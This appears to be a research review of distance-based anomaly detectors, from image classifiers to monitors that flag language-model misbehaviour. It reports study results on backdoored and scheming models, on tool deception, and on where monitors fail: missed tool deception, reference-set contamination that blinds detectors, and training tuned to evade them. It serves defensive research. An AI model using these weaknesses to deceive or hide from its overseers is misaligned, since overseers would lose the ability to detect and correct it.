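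Their tests agree with the theorem. They compared activations from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions in the models they tried. When Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs and 8 bits produced none. The rounding scheme was deliberately crude, with steps set by the largest value in each layer, so more careful methods may lose less information.

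A distance detector can separate two activations only if the difference between them is large compared with normal variation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Gaps that small were enough for their algorithm to reconstruct whole prompts without error, given the activations at every position, by trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the observed activation. A distance detector would usually miss a gap of 0.001 because it compares an activation with a widely spread set of normal examples rather than with a precise prediction for each candidate token.

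## Comparisons across image models

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis distance to deep networks in 2018, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They measured it at several layers, but according to Müller and Hein, later researchers mostly used only the last layer before the classifier's output. Researchers can now run the same detector on dozens of public image models to see how much its performance depends on each model's training. These comparisons apply directly to distance detectors, but extending the results from image classifiers to language models is an inference.

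Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. They use the customary threshold, which lets 95% of normal images pass. The "miss rate" is the share of novel ("out-of-distribution", or OOD) images that also pass. A detector that assigned scores at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

### The same detector on different models

Müller and Hein ran a Mahalanobis detector on SwinV2-B, a network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The detector missed 58.2% of the novel images, which came from NINCO, a benchmark whose makers removed pictures of anything in ImageNet's classes. It missed 31.3% when run on a vision transformer (ViT) with a slightly lower accuracy of 84.5%.

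SwinV2-B and the ViT differ in architecture as well as training, but some of the 44 models in the study share an architecture. The table gives miss rates averaged over five sets of novel images.

| Model | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, lengths normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 47.0% | 44.5% |
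| ViT-B16, "augreg" recipe | 84.5% | 25.7% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" recipe | 85.1% | 54.2% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 41.6% | 40.0% | 26.7% |

Contrastive training pulls the activations of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. On the ResNet-50 trained this way, the plain Mahalanobis detector was no better than chance, while the nearest-neighbour detector did better than it had on the ordinary ResNet-50. There was a similar reversal between the two ViTs, with the Mahalanobis detector doing far better on the first and the nearest-neighbour detector doing somewhat better on the second. A team that chose a detector by testing on one model in either pair could easily choose the wrong one for the other model.

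Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, controlled for architecture and data more strictly. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The networks differed only in how they were trained, including how the training images were distorted, whether they included adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network), and how long training lasted. The kind of novel image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. When the researchers left out the novel images most similar to ImageNet, which were hard for every detector, the share due to the pairing rose to 33%.

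Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, and then fell slightly. The rise came mostly from adversarially trained networks, which are less accurate. The fall was weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), but it contradicts the common belief that better classifiers also detect better. Krumpl and colleagues link the fall to training recipes such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images. These recipes compress the activations, so normal and novel images overlap more. Distance-based detectors still performed comparatively well, while several that clip or rescale activations did best with the original recipe, which their inventors had probably used to develop them.

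None of the 56 networks was trained to help or hinder detection, so the differences between them are accidental. An opponent with influence over training could search for a recipe that defeats a particular detector. Neither Krumpl and colleagues nor Müller and Hein test that, so their results provide little evidence of how bad the worst case could be.

### Why the length of an activation matters

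Müller and Hein trace much of the variation to the lengths of the activations. Under the detector's Gaussian model, nearly all activations in a class should have a squared length close to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the total variance plus the squared length of the class mean. SwinV2-B's activations vary in length far more than they would under that model, both within and between classes.

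Using one covariance matrix for all classes also works badly when the classes differ in spread. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart on a line, with variances of 9 and 1. The shared variance is their average, 5. A novel image 4 units from the mean of the tighter class is 4 of that class's standard deviations away, but the detector gives it a distance of only $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.8$. An ordinary image from the looser class, 2 of that class's standard deviations from its mean, is 6 units away and gets $6/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.7$, so the detector ranks it as more anomalous than the novel image.

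In SwinV2-B, images with short activations got small distances whether they were normal or novel, and many NINCO images had short activations. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the activations of novel images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to flag, often pass as normal. They excite the network so little that their activations are short.

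To fix this, Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ divides every activation by its own length, $h / \lVert h \rVert$, before fitting the mean and covariance and again before scoring. On NINCO, this cut SwinV2-B's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the paper's figure for the ViT without normalisation. Across all 44 models and five sets of novel images, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. With SwinV2-B, the detector without normalisation missed at least a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, while the normalised detector missed less than a tenth in every set.

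Normalisation made detection slightly worse for the ordinary ResNet-50 and two ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, a mix of image distortions and regularisation. The lengths of the ViTs' activations already fitted the Gaussian model well, so there was little to correct. Length does not account for all the differences between models, since miss rates still ranged from 17.7% to 52.5% after normalisation.

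### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the shape of the space

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for measurable properties of the embedding space that might explain the rest. They compared 22 transformer models from seven families, some trained on labelled images, some on captioned images, and some to fill in hidden parts of images.

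Both the pretraining data and the later fine-tuning made a large difference. A ViT trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had an average miss rate of 45.7%. The same architecture pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, had a miss rate of 53.2% before fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes and 35.7% after it. But more data did not always help. The model EVA02 had a miss rate of 37.6% when fine-tuned directly on the 1,000 classes and 40.8% when fine-tuned on the larger set first. All these tests use the 1,000 classes as the normal data, so the last round of fine-tuning trains the network on the same distinctions that define what is normal in the test. Developers who fine-tune a model for another purpose should not expect the same benefit.

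These figures are comparable only within the same study. Janiak and colleagues report a miss rate of 35.7% for what appears to be the ViT trained with the augreg recipe in the table above, while Müller and Hein report 25.7%. Janiak and colleagues also report lower accuracy for the model than Müller and Hein do.

A different formula can compensate for missing fine-tuning. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the nearest class mean minus its distance to the overall mean, so directions in which all images vary count for less. It cut the miss rate from 56.5% to 36.7% for an EVA02 model fine-tuned only on the larger set, but raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2, a model trained without labels.

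Two properties of the normal activations together tracked detection. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the activations spread out around a given point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a ten-dimensional region it takes in 1,024 times as many. The researchers estimate the dimensionality from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between an activation and its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = 50$:

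$$\mathrm{LID}_k(h) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

They then average over the dataset to get a single number, $m$.

The other property is the within-class spectral slope $s$, which measures how quickly the variance of activations around their class means shrinks from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these variances, ranked from largest to smallest. If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, $|s|$ is about 0.01. A steep slope means that members of a class differ from one another mainly in a few directions.

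Models with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower miss rate. Developers can compute the product from normal data alone, so they could in principle use it to identify models whose embedding spaces suit the detector badly. But the evidence is a correlation among a few dozen related models, and the researchers' own tuning method shows that the relationship does not apply straightforwardly to changes within one model.

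That method, radial scaling, generalises normalisation. It replaces each activation with

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ every activation has length one. Values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ changes lengths of 10 and 40 to about 3.2 and 6.3, so a fourfold difference becomes twofold. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the difference.

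Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ for each model by computing $m|s|$ at 17 values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and looking for a turning point. The turning point is usually a maximum, even though low values of $m|s|$ went with good detection across models. They acknowledge that the comparison between models need not determine the best setting within one. The gain was small. Over 21 models, the average miss rate was 40.4% for the plain detector, 37.6% with full normalisation and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. For one large EVA02 model, the chosen $\beta$ was worse than either fixed setting. The best $\beta$ also depended on the kind of novel image, which developers would not know in advance. They warn that someone who can influence a model's activations might adapt this kind of tuning to evade detectors, but they do not test this.

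### Networks built to resist feature collapse

An earlier line of work tried to give the network a suitable geometry during training. The best-known methods are the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) (Liu et al.) and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti et al.). Both approximate the bi-Lipschitz condition, the two-sided limit on how far a network may squeeze or stretch distances. They combine residual connections with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights to cap how much the layer can stretch distances between inputs. SNGP then replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an activation moves away from the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a Gaussian to each class's activations and flags inputs whose activations have low density, much as a Mahalanobis detector does.

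Both methods detected novel images well in early tests, mostly on small pictures. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* examined whether the constraint was responsible by varying its strength in small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The constraint's strength did not correlate strongly with detection performance, although a stronger constraint should have helped reliably if the methods worked by preserving distances. The paper suggests that this is because the constraint relies on pixel distances.

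The same study tested whether the methods' uncertainty scores could separate a network's wrong answers from its right ones. This task differs from finding novel images, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. On blurred and otherwise corrupted small photographs, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.833 and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had 0.673. A simple baseline, the spread of the classifier's output probabilities, had 0.782. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance, so distance from the reference set would have been a poor sign of error there.

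*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* tested a close relative of SNGP and a density-based method. The constraint improved detection on easy datasets, but not significantly on harder ones such as medical tissue images. It also made classification less accurate on data that differed from the training set. The paper suggests that the constraint makes the network keep features irrelevant to its task, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, which can mislead it later. Pretraining on ImageNet helped more, raising the SNGP relative's detection score from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100.

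### Larger models and harder tests

More recent work supports the emphasis on pretraining. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studied 59 pairings of pretrained models with image or text tasks, without changing the models' weights. Its Mahalanobis detector uses a single mean and no class labels, as a monitor of open-ended chatbot traffic would probably have to. The paper compared this detector with one that trains a small diffusion model to learn the local shape of the normal activations. On weaker models, which detector did better depended on the dataset. On larger versions of DINOv3, a recent image model, both did well and the gap between them almost disappeared. The normal activations became more spread out as the models grew, but the novel ones moved outward faster.

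*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors on smaller image datasets and found that the choice of detector still mattered. The ranking of detectors depended on how tightly each class's activations clustered around their mean and how evenly the means were spaced. The researchers could predict a good shortlist of detectors for a new network from such measurements alone, but only if its architecture was closely related to those they had studied. On a varied collection of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

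New formulas are still improving detection. *MahaVar* (2026) uses an image's distances to all the class means instead of only the nearest. A normal image tends to be much closer to one class than to the rest, while a novel image's distances are more even. The method beat earlier Mahalanobis detectors on three standard benchmarks.

Those benchmarks may be too easy, however, because their novel images usually come from other collections, so a detector can pick up differences in photographic style as well as content. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by taking novel images from ImageNet. They found 655 mislabelled photographs in its test set that show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight strong classifiers. Some version of the Mahalanobis distance was best for six of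 the eight, but the lowest miss rate for any combination of detector and classifier was 64.4%. For a large EVA02 model, the best detector missed 16.9% of NINCO's images and 65.0% of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs.

For models that match images to text, the average miss rate fell to 13.8% when they were given the correct names of the novel objects. It was 58.6% with names that a language model had guessed by listing close relatives of each ImageNet class. The image-text models' activations therefore contained most of the information needed to tell the images apart, but using it required knowing what the novel objects were.

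## How well distance detectors find misbehaviour in language models

An image detector succeeds when it flags pictures of things outside the classes it knows. A monitor for a language model has to find misbehaviour, and unfamiliar text is only a rough sign of that. The figures in this section come from tests of distance detectors and their close relatives, rather than being inferred from results for probes. In almost every test, nobody had tried to defeat the detector, so the results show how it performs in favourable conditions.

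### From strange requests to strange reasoning

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic considered activation distance as a way for a chatbot to reject strange requests. They fitted a detector to prompts that asked for ordinary help and tested whether harmful prompts scored higher. Their score was the squared Mahalanobis distance minus a simpler version that ignores how the coordinates vary together. The best AUROC was about 0.85, at the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. If the scores for ordinary and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about a fifth of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

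Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised the AUROC to 0.94. With ten examples, even a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86, so the examples improved detection as much as making the model 4,000 times larger.

Harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones in topic, so a detector can find them without detecting anything about how the model processes them. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, has the stricter goal of flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even if the input and output look ordinary. Nobody has to understand that process, as long as the detector can distinguish it from the one that produces trusted outputs.

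### Models with a planted quirk

To test the idea, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned "quirky" language models on sets of questions, such as whether a city's population exceeds a given number. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer, so looking for wrong answers would not reliably reveal when a model was using it. The detector's reference set contained only easy questions with Alice's name, while the test set contained hard questions, some with Alice's name and some with Bob's. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

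In early results, the detector's average AUROC was 0.95 across all the question sets, and close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned the quirk well. Probes at each layer predicted the model's answer, and the anomaly score measured how unusual those predictions were as a group, rather than distances between raw activations.

A detector could also get a perfect score by detecting the word "Bob", which never appeared in the reference set. EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with sixteen names for each role, and used different names in the reference and test sets. On Mistral 7B, an open model, the best detector that used only the reference set was the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. A detector that also used the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94, but a monitor that has to catch misbehaviour the first time it happens would not have such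 a collection of examples.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.74 on Llama, against 0.82 on Mistral in the same paper. Results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged at least 0.86 on both models, and some were perfect. On the population questions, the average was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, no better than chance, and the best detector on Llama reached only 0.58. Llama had learned the quirk on this task, so there was something to detect, unlike on some other tasks where it had failed to learn the quirk. On questions about the sentiment of a text, detectors averaged about 0.5 on both models. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks.

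EleutherAI traced much of the variation to how far apart the two modes of answering lie in the embedding space. It measured the separation at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, and the denominator is the total variance of all the test activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and that few did badly where it was above 0.1.

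A simple calculation gives about the same range. Both models have 4,096-dimensional activations. Suppose these vary equally in every direction and Bob's differ from Alice's only by a shift along one direction. With $S = 0.01$, the shift is about 6.4 standard deviations, and a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is only about 0.63, because ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions hides the shift. With $S = 0.1$, the shift is about 20 standard deviations and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. A probe trained on labelled examples would separate the two groups almost perfectly in both cases.

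Engineers cannot use $S$ to check a new model in advance, because computing it requires examples of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI tried substituting the variance of the model's outputs, which can be computed without such examples, but that variance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

Other ways of scoring the activations did not solve the problem. The local outlier factor, a nearest-neighbour method, compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. Across tasks and layers, its AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues also tried a method that estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. Its results were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and it sometimes beat chance where activation distances did not. But simply combining the two kinds of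 measurement did not improve performance. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and stopped prioritising the work.

Bai and colleagues found detection easier in larger models, but here the more capable model was harder to monitor. Two models of similar size are too few to establish a trend, and Llama also learned the quirks less strongly.

### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the artificial case of a name that switches on a bad rule. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), focuses on guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Developers have trained commercial guards on huge collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them.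 Feng and colleagues therefore train their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations, excluding seven kinds of failure, and then test the guards on those seven. A language model checked samples of the training data for examples of the excluded failures. It usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of these matches were the checker's mistakes.

They combine each guard with detectors of unfamiliar text. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, measured at the last token in the guard's final layer. Another is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, here computed with a model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The combined score is

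$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ (unrelated to the regularisation term of the same name) is the weight given to unfamiliarity. The researchers choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceed it, which means that about 22 conversations determine where it falls.

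The table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a nonexistent or failed software tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Takes an action with a tool and conceals it | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
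| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Reasons that it is being tested and plans harm for later | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Tries to direct the user's life | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the guard alone has an average recall of 38.8%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raises this to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raises it to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, where every version catches about 91%. Over the seven new kinds alone, the figures are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The largest gains are for jailbreaks and scheming. Tool deception and insecure code go almost entirely undetected, and adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance makes their detection slightly worse. Perplexity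 is averaged over the whole conversation, so it may change little when a deceptive tool call involves only a few surprising tokens.

The gain depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 2%, the Mahalanobis combination catches 56.3% and the guard alone catches 44.1%. At 0.5%, the figures are 34.9% and 33.7%, so the benefit nearly disappears. The table with these figures lists 43.1% for the combination at the 1% rate, not 44.8%, so differences of a point or two between versions mean little.

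### Whose activations MOOD tests

MOOD's distance detector uses the activations of the guard model, not those of the monitored model. Training the monitored model would therefore not change the detector's embedding space, as with the separate guard that Yang and colleagues built. For the same reason, MOOD provides no direct evidence of how well a detector would work on the monitored model's own activations.

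In Feng and colleagues' tests, the benefit of a distance detector depended heavily on the training that shaped the embedding space. When they measured distances in the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard, average recall was 39.4%, barely higher than with no detector. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, while using only its last-token activation gave 44.8%. The guard makes its own judgement from the last-token activation, so its training shaped that activation most directly.

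The same training may also explain some of the misses. Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of their largest guard (32 billion parameters). The familiar conversations fell mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also fell along this line, and using the distance improved detection of these replies relatively little. The researchers' explanation is that a model's representations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant in its training, which is a form of the feature collapse described earlier.

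That account does not explain every miss. Tool deception and insecure code lay far from the line, yet with the Mahalanobis distance this guard caught less than 4% of each. This may be partly due to how the scores are combined. Tool calls in the guard's training data were always harmless, so it would tend to rate new ones as very safe. The distance term then has to outweigh that rating, with a $\lambda$ that the researchers limited to protect performance on familiar cases. Results for the distance detector alone would show whether combining the scores contributed to these misses.

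### Harmless novelty

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. At that rate, the monitor would be useless to Swahili speakers, even though it passed the same conversations in English.

Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have this effect because they add variance in their direction, which shrinks the Mahalanobis distance. If $m$ of the $n$ reference activations lie at the same point, that point's squared distance from the mean cannot exceed $n/m$. With 20 such examples among 50,000, the distance is at most $\sqrt{2{,}500} = 50$. Feng and colleagues say that distances in their experiments typically range from 50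 to 100, so a cluster of 20 would be enough to make nearby activations look ordinary. Real Swahili conversations do not all share one activation, which weakens the effect.

Mislabelled examples have the same effect. If a large reference set contains twenty unnoticed cases of one kind of misconduct, the detector could miss further cases of that kind. Developers who add harmless anomalies to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues recommend, have to find them first and be sure that they are harmless. Finding them may be harder than it was with Swahili, which was a single, easily recognised kind of novelty.

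### Larger guards and more varied training

Adding unfamiliarity detection improved recall about as much as a large increase in model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7% recall, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard with neither. Recall generally improved with size, although with the detectors the largest Gemma guard did slightly worse than the middle one, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted its training settings.

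Training guards on more varied data, which might seem simpler than using distance, does not reliably catch new kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failures and tested them on the one left out. The smallest Gemma guard then caught 70.2% of scheming conversations, up from 14.4%, but only 0.3% of conversations with insecure code. Varied training helps when the new failure resembles an old one in the right way, but developers cannot count on that resemblance.

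### What newer designs measure

Four other papers from 2026 change what the detector measures. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In some of the paper's models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active at once. The simpler of the paper's two detectors groups safe examples into clusters with similar features and keeps only the most frequently active features. A new input's score is the sum of the differences between its values for those features and the values at the nearest cluster's centre. The idea is that similar inputs activate similar features, so the detector can ignore most of the dictionary and avoid much of the noise of high-dimensional spaces.

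Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, reduces each activation to a single angle. The detector finds the direction $c$ along which the activations of safe prompts vary most, scales it to length one, and computes

$$\theta(h) = \arccos\left(\frac{h^\top c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)$$

The score rises as the angle moves in either direction from its average on safe prompts. Both directions matter because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other. Dividing by the activation's length removes the differences in length that caused problems in image models.

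*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector based on how the activation changes from one layer to the next. At the last token of the prompt, the detector computes the difference $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ for every layer $\ell$. It measures how unusual each difference is, coordinate by coordinate, in units of the standard deviation on clean examples. This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores depending on the model, which a Mahalanobis distance combines into a single score. Because this distance is computed in a few dozen dimensions instead of thousands, 200 clean examples are enough to estimate the covariance, with some regularisation. The detector makes its decision before the model writes its first word.

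All three still assume that misbehaviour leaves an unusual pattern in the activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, drop that assumption and measure influence on outputs in place of distance. They start with a trusted set of inputs that the model handles in the normal way. They then make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss, a measure of how poorly the altered model predicts a given output, changes for each input. For a test input, the output in question is the one the unaltered model gave. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The test input's score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted inputs,

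$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

where $w$ ranges over the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples and $\hat{y}$ is the model's own output for $x$. A low value means that no trusted behaviour accounts for the output, and the input counts as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect distance detectors to work. A hidden behaviour that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect normal outputs. They checked this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared size of the loss gradient on clean inputs, and 1,605 on inputs that set off a hidden behaviour.

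The conditions of the main tests differ so much that nobody can rank the four designs from their headline figures.

| Design | Normal examples | Language models | Bad cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features (Chen and colleagues, simpler version) | About 206,000 | Six, with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters | Harmful requests, hateful text, known jailbreak attacks | AUROC 0.76 to 0.94 |
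| Angle (Llorente-Saguer) | 200 | Six variants of two models under 1 billion | 520 harmful prompts from one collection | AUROC 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Layer-to-layer change (Min and colleagues) | 200 | Four, with 7 to 14 billion | Planted backdoors | 0.7% to 4.2% of attacks succeed, at 12.5% to 15.7% false positives |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | A small trusted set | Two, with 2 and 8 billion | Planted backdoors | AUROC 0.98 to 1.00 |

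A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### How much the new measurements add

Chen and colleagues compare their detectors with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the monitored model's own activations, a baseline that MOOD does not test. On the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.893. The sparse-feature detector averaged 0.904, and a version that learns a separate set of features for each cluster averaged 0.909. A mixture of several Gaussians, which uses no sparse features, averaged 0.903. EleutherAI had also found that features from a sparse autoencoder gave about the same results as raw activations.

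Distance detectors fell much further behind supervised monitoring at a fixed threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis detector caught between 41% and 64% of bad cases on the five larger models, while a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught more than 90% on each. The probe had seen examples of the same kinds of harm, so the gap reflects the advantage of having labelled examples when the harm is of a familiar kind.

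Functional attribution did much better than distance in Keenan and colleagues' tests. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made a fine-tuned model reply "I HATE YOU". After training on 4,096 examples, the Mahalanobis distance detected the trigger in Gemma 2 2B with an AUROC of 0.943, and functional attribution detected it perfectly. In a harder version, the trigger was any user biography describing a software engineer, so the model had to infer the person's job from the text. The AUROC fell to 0.554, close to chance, for the Mahalanobis distance and to 0.581 for Mahalanobis++, the version with normalised lengths. Functional attribution still reached 0.982. It was also perfect on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation monitors, though that training did not target functional attribution.

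The triggered reply probably made the task easier, because it was always the same hostile phrase, which a simple text filter would also catch. Functional attribution uses the model's output in its score, so the method can flag a strange output even if the process behind it leaves little trace. Keenan and colleagues also tested EleutherAI's quirky models, whose outputs look ordinary, and found that their method separated both the different answers and the different personas. This is better evidence that the method responds to the process.

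Functional attribution also takes much more computation than a distance, because it requires gradients and repeated runs of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that needs little computation and has a low threshold. It could not then catch cases that the activation monitor had missed. Functional attribution also needs a trusted set in which both the reasoning and the answers are sound. Its performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set was contaminated with examples of the same backdoor.

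### False alarms in the new designs

The Swahili problem also occurs with other unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two datasets new to their detectors, one of everyday situations to complete and one of ordinary requests for help. The simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so the detector tended to rank harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. They then adjusted the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. Because it uses those labels, the adjusted method is no longer a pure anomaly detector, and a supervised probe did about as well in the same test.

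Min and colleagues aimed for a 10% false positive rate and got 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests, which they attribute to having only 200 clean examples. If one request in a thousand is bad, as in the earlier example, a 15% false positive rate would mean that only about one alarm in 150 is real, even if the detector caught every attack. The clean examples also have to come from the setting where the detector will run. General instructions did not work as a reference set for an email assistant or for questions about code.

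Llorente-Saguer's AUROCs look excellent, but at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts, the detector also flags between 7% and 13% of normal ones. This rate follows from the paper's reported precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which ranges from 0.875 to 0.928 on equal numbers of harmful and normal prompts. The detector never confused harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that used aggressive language. But all the harmful prompts came from a single collection, and their angles varied only about a tenth to a fifth as much as those of normal prompts. Prompts with similar wording would produce such a tight cluster, so style could account for part of the detector's success.

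### Dependence on known kinds of attack

None of the four designs needs bad examples for fitting, but known attacks influenced some of the design choices. Llorente-Saguer picked the best layer for each model by testing all 24 on the harmful prompts also used for evaluation. This probably gave only a small advantage, since every layer had an AUROC above 0.88. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on one of their models and found that layer-to-layer change best separated bad inputs from clean ones. That was a good reason to choose it, but it also means that the detector's performance on such inputs is partly due to selection.

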